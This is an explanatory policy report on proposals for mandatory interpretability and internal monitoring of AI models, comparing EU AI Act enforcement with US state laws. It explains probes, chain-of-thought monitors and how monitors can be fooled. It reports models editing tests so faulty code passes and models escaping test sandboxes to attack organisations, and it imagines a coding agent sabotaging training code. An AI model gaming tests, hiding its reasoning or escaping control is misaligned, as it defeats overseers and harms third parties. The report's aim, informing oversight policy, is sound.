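# Industry resistance to mandatory interpretability and internal monitoring of AI models

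## What would companies be required to do?

Proposals for mandatory interpretability would require AI companies to use methods that explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations rather than from its outputs alone. Proposals for mandatory internal monitoring would require them to watch those computations, or the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, while the model runs. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to ask for steps in this direction, chiefly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. The companies have agreed to some requests and resisted others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute over outside inspection, in which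 auditors want more access to models and companies restrict it to protect trade secrets and private data.

The two sides are often arguing about different proposals, because "opening the black box" can mean at least five things. A company may accept one and reject another without contradicting itself.

### Why a neural network is a black box

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. A programmer wrote that feature, and another programmer can find the lines of code responsible for it. Neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and most other modern AI, are trained instead. Engineers choose the network's general design, its training data and a training procedure,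 which then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its engineers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Reading the code therefore does not help much. A neural network's code is mostly instructions for multiplying and adding. Whatever makes the network refuse one loan and grant the next lies in the weights, which no human wrote or labelled. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concedes that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Computer Weekly quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that how and why general-purpose models behave as they do "is often difficult to predict, even for developers". Governments want to look inside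 models for this reason, but a company can also cite these admissions to argue that nobody should yet compel it to do so.

A company can access the internals of a network it owns. For each input, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer on the way to its output. The activations differ with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. The company can record all the activations, but it has no reference for looking up what they mean.

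### Explaining decisions and publishing documents

This section uses two imaginary systems to distinguish the duties. The first is a bank's loan-screening model, a small neural network that scores applicants on their income, debts and payment history. The bank refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. The second is a frontier developer's coding agent, a large language model that writes software, runs tests and edits files with little supervision. It sometimes works on the systems the company uses to train its next model.

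The oldest duty is to explain a decision to the person affected. A bank that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the main reasons, for example that her debts were too high for her income. The explanation need not describe the model's internals. The bank might find a reason by changing one entry at a time and seeing when the score crosses the cut-off, but that may not be the true reason. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, under which an accurate explanation reflects the actual reason for the output, and argues that methods which see only inputs and outputs are often unreliable at providing one. Amodei mentions mortgage assessment as a field where the law already keeps opaque models out because decisions must be explainable. The duty hardly applies to the coding agent, because nobody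 is refused anything when it rewrites a file, so there is nobody to whom the company would owe a reason.

A second duty is to publish documents about a model and its tests. Developers already do some of this in model cards or system cards, which are reports that accompany a release, and in safety frameworks, which set out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. The bank might publish what data it trained on and how approval rates differ between groups. For models used inside a developer, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures that closely fits the coding agent. The list includes which tasks the model does, whether it runs without human direction for seconds or for days, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to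 get the model to fool its monitors. Public answers would stay general, and sensitive detail would go to regulators or trusted third parties. A developer could disclose all of this without understanding why its model behaves as it does.

### Letting inspectors in

The third duty is to give independent evaluators, whom some laws call auditors, access to the model itself. An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the developer with access to internal systems. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect internals such as weights and activations. Specialists call the range between the two grey-box access, which might include seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues add a further category, outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training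 data and the company's own test results.

The boundaries between types of access are not settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a view of the model's raw written reasoning as black-box access, although ordinary customers may never see that text. It also treats information and time as separate dimensions of access, which makes sense because limited access for a month could be more useful than full access for three days. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

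How much access an auditor needs to a model's internals depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks as auditors and varying how deeply each could access the model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. In one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and more computing power helped the auditor more than deeper access did. In another task, the auditor had to distinguish lies from honest replies in four large language models, and access to a single hidden layer made the crucial difference.

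Based on this evidence, the bank's inspector should first ask for more test cases, while the coding agent's inspector should first ask for access to the model's internals. The evidence is limited, though, because the classifiers each took only five input values and were trained on synthetic data, and a lie in a reply is simpler to detect than sabotage spread over a week of code changes.

### Looking inside before release

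The fourth duty would require a company to study its own model's internals with interpretability methods before releasing the model. A company could do this without giving outside inspectors access, and vice versa.

OpenAI's work on sparse circuits is an example of what such a study can find. Its researchers trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. They then studied how a model trained on Python code closes a piece of text with the correct quotation mark, single or double. They isolated a handful of components responsible. Some recorded which mark had opened the text, and another copied that record to the end. These components still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted these few connections. This explanation is complete, but it covers only one small behavior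 of a model far smaller than those on the market.

At the bank, a study of this kind might test whether the network has inferred an applicant's ethnicity from her address, even though the bank left ethnicity out of the inputs. At the developer, it might look for a hidden trigger that makes the coding agent insert faulty code. Amodei hopes for a more general "brain scan" with a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie, a drive for power or a weakness that attackers could exploit.

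A law would also have to specify who the explanation is for. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a developer, a doctor and a policymaker need different accounts of the same model, and that current methods tend to produce findings such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together". A loan officer could not use such a finding. Most of the methods also require direct access to weights and activations, so an outsider with black-box access could not repeat the company's study to check it.

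### Watching the model while it runs

The fifth duty would require a company to monitor the model as it runs after release, through its activations or its written reasoning.

Engineers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as dishonesty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, describes how to build one that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The engineers collect harmful and harmless prompts, run them through the model and record the activations at a middle layer. They then fit a set of weights *w* that separates the two kinds. In the simplest version, a prompt's score is the average of *w*·*x*₁ to *w*·*x*ₙ, where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations for its *n* words or word fragments. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the system can block the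 request or send it to a larger model to check. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes linear probes like this one as the most studied type, often in a form that reads a single layer at a single word.

Probes add little to the cost of running a model because they use activations it already computes. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes matched a language model on the same screening at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They say the work informed probes now running in Gemini, Google's public model, but also report that their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

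A reasoning model writes step-by-step text, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. A monitor, typically a second language model, reads this text and flags anything suspicious. The company can then block the action, substitute a safer one or call in a human. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this kind of monitoring caught models subverting the tests in coding tasks. In the running example, the agent is told to repair a fault, and its chain of thought contains a plan to edit the test so that the faulty code passes.

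A chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warn that it can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place in the activations. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone reading the chain of thought can tell what the model will do. The "monitorability tax" is the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts to keep the reasoning readable.

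This tax does not apply to the bank's model, because the model produces a score and no chain of thought. A rule about written reasoning would therefore not cover it, but a rule about activations could cover both systems.

### Two meanings of "internal monitoring"

The phrase "internal monitoring" causes confusion because some people use it to mean monitoring what happens inside a model, while others mean monitoring models that are still in training or that only the company's own staff use.

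Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They explain that regulators care because staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, some of them built to comply with any request, and because a company may allow such a system to change experimental code or start training runs. Unlike public products, internal systems leave no traces in user complaints or press reports, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes them as the systems AI researchers know and understand least.

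Kwon and Casper's definition would exclude a coding agent that the developer also sells to customers. The proposal by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues would cover any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or safety testing, whether or not customers can also buy it.

Either kind of monitoring can exist without the other. A company might run probes on its public chatbot but not monitor its in-house agent, or review the in-house agent's actions each week without reading its activations or chain of thought. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, provides for oversight of in-house use by requiring quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The term "internal monitoring" is clearest when it refers only to monitoring activations and chains of thought, wherever the model runs, including in training and in-house use.

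### Disclosure, result or method

Legislators can write most of these duties in three ways. A disclosure duty requires a company to report what it does. A result duty requires it to reach a stated outcome by any means it chooses. A method duty requires it to use a specific technique. The examples below are invented.

| Form of duty | Loan-screening model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The bank publishes how it tests for unequal treatment | The developer reports whether it monitors the agent, and how |
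| Result | Approval rates for two groups may differ by no more than a set amount | The developer must catch a set share of sabotage attempts that testers plant |
| Method | The bank must examine activations for traces of ethnicity | The developer must run probes or a chain-of-thought monitor on every task |

Each form of duty has a weakness. A company can satisfy a disclosure duty by admitting that it does nothing. A result duty needs a measure that a regulator can check. Fairness gaps are one such measure, but for monitoring, Korbak and colleagues say it is still unclear how accurate a monitor must be before anyone should rely on it. A method duty is the easiest to verify but also the most likely to become outdated. For example, a statute that prescribed chain-of-thought monitoring would be awkward to apply to a future model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

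Much of the industry's stated position depends on which kind of duty is proposed. In his essay, Amodei opposed making companies run interpretability tests while the practice was so young, but he asked for a law requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability before release. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, favours publishing monitorability scores in model cards as a voluntary norm (*Issue Brief*, 2026). A company that says it is against mandatory interpretability may object only to a requirement to use particular methods. The immaturity of the science is a serious argument against prescribing a method, but a much weaker one against making companies disclose what they do. It is an argument against requiring a result only where no other technique can deliver that result.

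## What does EU law require, and how can the Commission enforce it?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to explain decisions, document and test their models, and track them after release. The Act divides these duties between two groups. Companies that supply or use high-risk systems, such as the bank with its loan-screening model, must make the output understandable and in some cases explain a decision to the person affected. Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models, such as the one behind the coding agent, must test the model, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. National authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems, while the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

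### Explaining high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so it covers the bank's model. Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) to design it so that the deployer (the organisation that uses it) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. Annex IV sets out the technical documentation the provider must keep, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the measures that help deployers interpret the output.

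Neither provision requires an explanation of the network's internal computations. The bank could tell its loan officers what a given score means, how often the model is wrong at that score, and which entries usually change it. It would then have a good case that it had met Article 13, even if nobody had examined the network's activations.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. For example,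 a refused loan applicant could ask whether the system's score settled the matter or only informed a loan officer. The bank must explain even if it bought the model from a supplier that discloses little. Article 86 adds to the rights that EU data-protection law already gave people over automated decisions.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed most of them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how legislators separated it from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect in time. The postponed rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

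It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86, the right to an explanation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include Article 13 and the documentation duty, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027, and an applicant who disagreed would probably have to go to court.

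### The most capable general-purpose models

The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by organising attempts to find their weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

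These duties have bound companies since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news article, reports that models already on the market when the duties began have a transitional period, and that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer.

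A Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplies the details that Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, publishes the full text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, along with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting.

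The Act is binding, and signing the voluntary Code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that refuse to sign, as some have, must show compliance by other means. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and stresses that signing does not replace the law or exempt a company from it.

Article 55 requires evaluation but does not specify that outsiders must carry it out. Only the Code contains a firm commitment to use independent evaluators. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company that had not signed the Code could contest her reading.

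### What the Code covers inside the model

The Safety and Security chapter refers to a model's internals or written reasoning in several places, with varying force.

| Place in the chapter | What it covers | Force for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5, monitoring after release | Watching hidden chains of thought | An example they must take into account |
| Measure 3.5, outside evaluators after release | Free access to chains of thought, including those of the version with the fewest safeguards | A commitment, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe |
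| Measure 5.1, safety mitigations | Transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning | An example of an "emerging" mitigation |
| Measure 7.5, reports to the AI Office | Whether the chain of thought has become harder for humans to read | An example of relevant information |
| Appendix 3.4, evaluation before release | Access to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought | A commitment, "as appropriate" |

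Measure 5.1 of the Code commits signatories to appropriate safety mitigations and lists eight kinds as examples. Chain-of-thought transparency appears last, among the emerging techniques. Because the list only gives examples, a developer could choose other mitigations and still keep its commitment. The list also includes removing training data that might teach a model to write reasoning that misrepresents how it reached its answer. If the coding agent's reasoning became unreadable after a change in training, the developer would not automatically have broken the Code. It would have to consider whether its safeguards still worked, and the AI Office could expect the developer's report to include the change.

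The chapter does not require any specific interpretability method. Its examples of model evaluation include question sets, benchmarks, simulated attacks and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Nearly all of these rely on observing what the model does. The glossary comes closest to interpretability, suggesting that evaluators could use reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings". An appendix lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk but does not specify how a company should remedy it.

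Signatories may still eventually have to use interpretability, because they commit to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what companies commonly do. If a probe became the best available test for sabotage by a coding agent, the AI Office could argue that the existing commitment already covered it. The Code therefore contains something close to the result duty described earlier, and the methods needed to meet it can change as the science advances.

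Appendix 3.4 requires a developer to give its own evaluation teams adequate access to a model's activations, chains of thought, logits and gradients. Logits are the raw scores the model gives each possible next word, and gradients measure how the output would change if the model's internal numbers changed slightly. Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent evaluators.

The glossary limits "as appropriate" by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose. A developer that refused to provide activations would therefore have to argue that the evaluation did not need them. That argument would be plausible for a simple check of approval rates but much weaker for lie detection, which in Goyal and colleagues' tests depended on access to the model's internals.

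Under the Code, signatories also agree not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model after release or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in rare cases. Before release, however, a signatory may go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. If the search finds nobody, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

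The chapter covers models used only by a developer's own staff less thoroughly. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report how they have used it to build, oversee or evaluate other models. They also agree to isolate models in sandboxes, closed computing environments that keep them from copying themselves elsewhere. But the chapter's clearest reference to monitoring hidden chains of thought concerns post-market monitoring, which starts when a model goes on the market, so it does not cover the coding agent while the developer keeps it in-house.

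### From a question to an evaluation

The Commission prefers to begin informally. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its note about the change on 2 August 2026, calls technical compliance dialogues the Commission's "first tool of choice". The AI Office had held such talks with developers for a year before it could compel anyone to answer.

The Commission can request the documentation a company must keep under the Act, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state the legal basis, the purpose, the information sought, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company beforehand but does not have to. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts advising the AI Office, can also trigger a request if it gives substantiated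 reasons.

*Article 92* of the AI Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, but the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's written answers are insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks across the Union, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, even if no information request has failed. Before an evaluation, the Office may again hold a structured dialogue with the company, this time about its internal tests and safeguards.

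To carry out the evaluation, the Commission can adopt a decision requesting access to the model. Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces (which let software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording left it unclear how much access companies might have to give, and the Commission provided more detail in July 2026.

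### What access may include

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began. Each access decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. Access may include:

- programming interfaces and internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
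- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model.

The list is open-ended, and access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider must remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede a proper evaluation.

The list does not name activations, but anyone who can run a model from its weights can record them. An evaluator who can change the system's state could also switch off part of a network and observe the effect. The Commission could therefore apply interpretability methods to a company's model, even though neither the Act nor the Code names a method that the company must apply itself.

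The main limit is proportionality, which means that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission could justify a request for weights if it suspected that the coding agent had a hidden tendency to sabotage its developer's work, but the same request would be hard to defend in a dispute about a missing summary of training data.

The Commission can also require a company to switch off logging of what evaluators do with the model, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. This prevents the developer from learning the questions and preparing its model for them. The power is likely to be contentious because it also removes a record that the company's security staff would normally use to detect theft.

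The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It normally chooses them through an open call or from a standing list, though it may appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or funding, as well as contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can still consider the many specialists who have worked with the large developers. The company may object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

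### How confidential material is protected

Experts must agree to keep what they see confidential and to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess those protocols before appointing an expert and may dismiss one who lets them lapse. A general duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties also applies.

Once formal proceedings begin, the European Commission may disclose business secrets only under set conditions. It can ask a company to mark what is secret, justify each claim and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It may also disclose marked material if it rejects the claim of secrecy or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first warn the company and allow a week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission may issue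 a reasoned decision, and must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

A company accused of an infringement needs to see the evidence against it, but that evidence may contain another company's secrets. The regulation therefore gives unredacted documents only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the accused company engages and names in advance. They may not share the contents with the company. The Commission can require them to read the documents on its premises, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them.

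These safeguards mainly address leaks to competitors and the public. They would do less against a skilled intruder who targeted an expert's computer. However, the access list permits evaluators to work on the company's own infrastructure, which would avoid moving the weights.

### Findings, reply and fine

The Commission can request information and access before it opens proceedings that can lead to a fine. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before proceedings open, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement.

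Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing and may ask for more time if it gives reasons. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission can then close the case or adopt a decision.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

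The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and there are four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the Act's relevant provisions
- ignoring a request for information, or answering it misleadingly
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has required, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing a model
- failing to give access for an evaluation.

The same maximum fine applies to all four grounds, so a company that refuses to give the Commission access to its model risks as large a fine as one that breaks the substantive rules. The Commission could fine a signatory that broke the Code of Practice, for example by withholding activations from an outside evaluator, only if it showed that the signatory had also infringed the Act. It must, however, take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

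A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, including an information request, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Arab48 instead links the thirty-odd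 replies to safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and distinguishes the two sets.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a "simple" request about some AI systems, but any reply it gives must not be misleading. But Article 91, which governs requests about general-purpose models, requires the provider to answer.

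In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported on 17 October that the AI Office was looking into both companies and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

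The dispute concerns models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Article 55 could apply even without an escape, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

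The outcome will affect internal monitoring. On the official's reading, the Commission could act after the coding agent had left the developer's systems and caused damage, but not while the agent was quietly altering training code inside the company. Under the argument from development risks, the Commission could act earlier. The companies may also point out that the July incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines, a power it gained on 2 August. The Commission could answer that a failure to assess risks had continued after that date.

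Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, according to ECO, although Bloomberg reports that the Commission approached them in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. She confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports but said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, a duty to report incidents depends on companies' internal monitoring, because they can report only the incidents they detect.

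The companies replied on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not announced a fine or a decision requesting access to either company's models, so the access powers described above had not been publicly tested.

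### Does the Commission have enough staff?

In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. They called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they praised the existing staff but said they were few and constantly busy with urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following frontier AI developments. They also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, as at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

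The European Commission says it prepared for August 2026 by establishing the "structures and competencies" it needed. Its note gives no headcount, so it does not show how close the AI Office is to the chairs' figures.

The workload depends heavily on how many companies the rules cover. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. Signatories must generally update their report on each of their most capable models every six months, so even one such model per provider would produce 10 to 30 updates a year, on top of the reports that accompany new releases. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test.

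Outside experts, including the scientific panel's 60 members, can help the AI Office. But examining a frontier model's weights takes different skills from reading replies to a questionnaire. It requires engineers who can run the model, design experiments on its internals and recognise when a company's set-up is obstructing them. The enforcement record up to early December 2026 shows that the AI Office can manage questionnaires, but not yet whether it can carry out such an examination.

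## What do US laws and bills require, and who would enforce them?

US law on frontier AI mostly requires companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious accidents. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites these laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. State attorneys general enforce the three laws by suing. Congress has not passed such a law, but one detailed bill would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed inspectors and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model.

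Neither the three state laws nor that bill explicitly requires interpretability or the monitoring of activations or chains of thought. They could still lead to internal monitoring if companies publish promises to do it or inspectors choose methods that involve it.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

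A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. It must also cover models in internal use, including the risk that one of them gets around the company's oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by evading control.

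The company decides what its framework promises. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. If the developer of the coding agent writes that staff will review a sample of the agent's logs each month, or that probes will run on every task, it must do so, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation. A cautious legal department might therefore advise the company to promise the monthly reviews and run the probes without mentioning them. A company can also drop a promise by changing its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

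When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

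The state has few ways to find out whether a company has kept its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. According to the committee's analysis, earlier versions of the bill included independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million, but lawmakers dropped both to answer opponents. At a hearing in August 2026, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California also passed two laws in 2026 about those who might check compliance: SB 813 on verification bodies and AB 1405 on auditors.

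### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and bring the act close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws have identical requirements for frameworks and release reports and an identical definition of catastrophic risk.

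New York gives developers less time to disclose an incident, only 72 hours, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, can write and enforce rules. Without a new statute, the office could ask developers for more detail about how they monitor internal systems, although a company could challenge any rule that went beyond the act. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay for their own supervision.

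The Attorney General can sue large developers that fail to report or make false statements. Before the amendments, the New York Law Journal (2025) put the penalty for a first violation at $1 million and called the stakes modest.

### Illinois's SB 315

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an outside audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The thresholds match California's, and the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. The law firm Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the effective date. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), gives that date only for the audit duty and some others, and says the rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

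The auditor must have relevant expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. It assesses the developer's internal controls, decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and identifies material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. California's Attorney General has no such source of evidence. Cooley, which advises companies on these audits, warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" because they expose gaps between written policy and actual practice.

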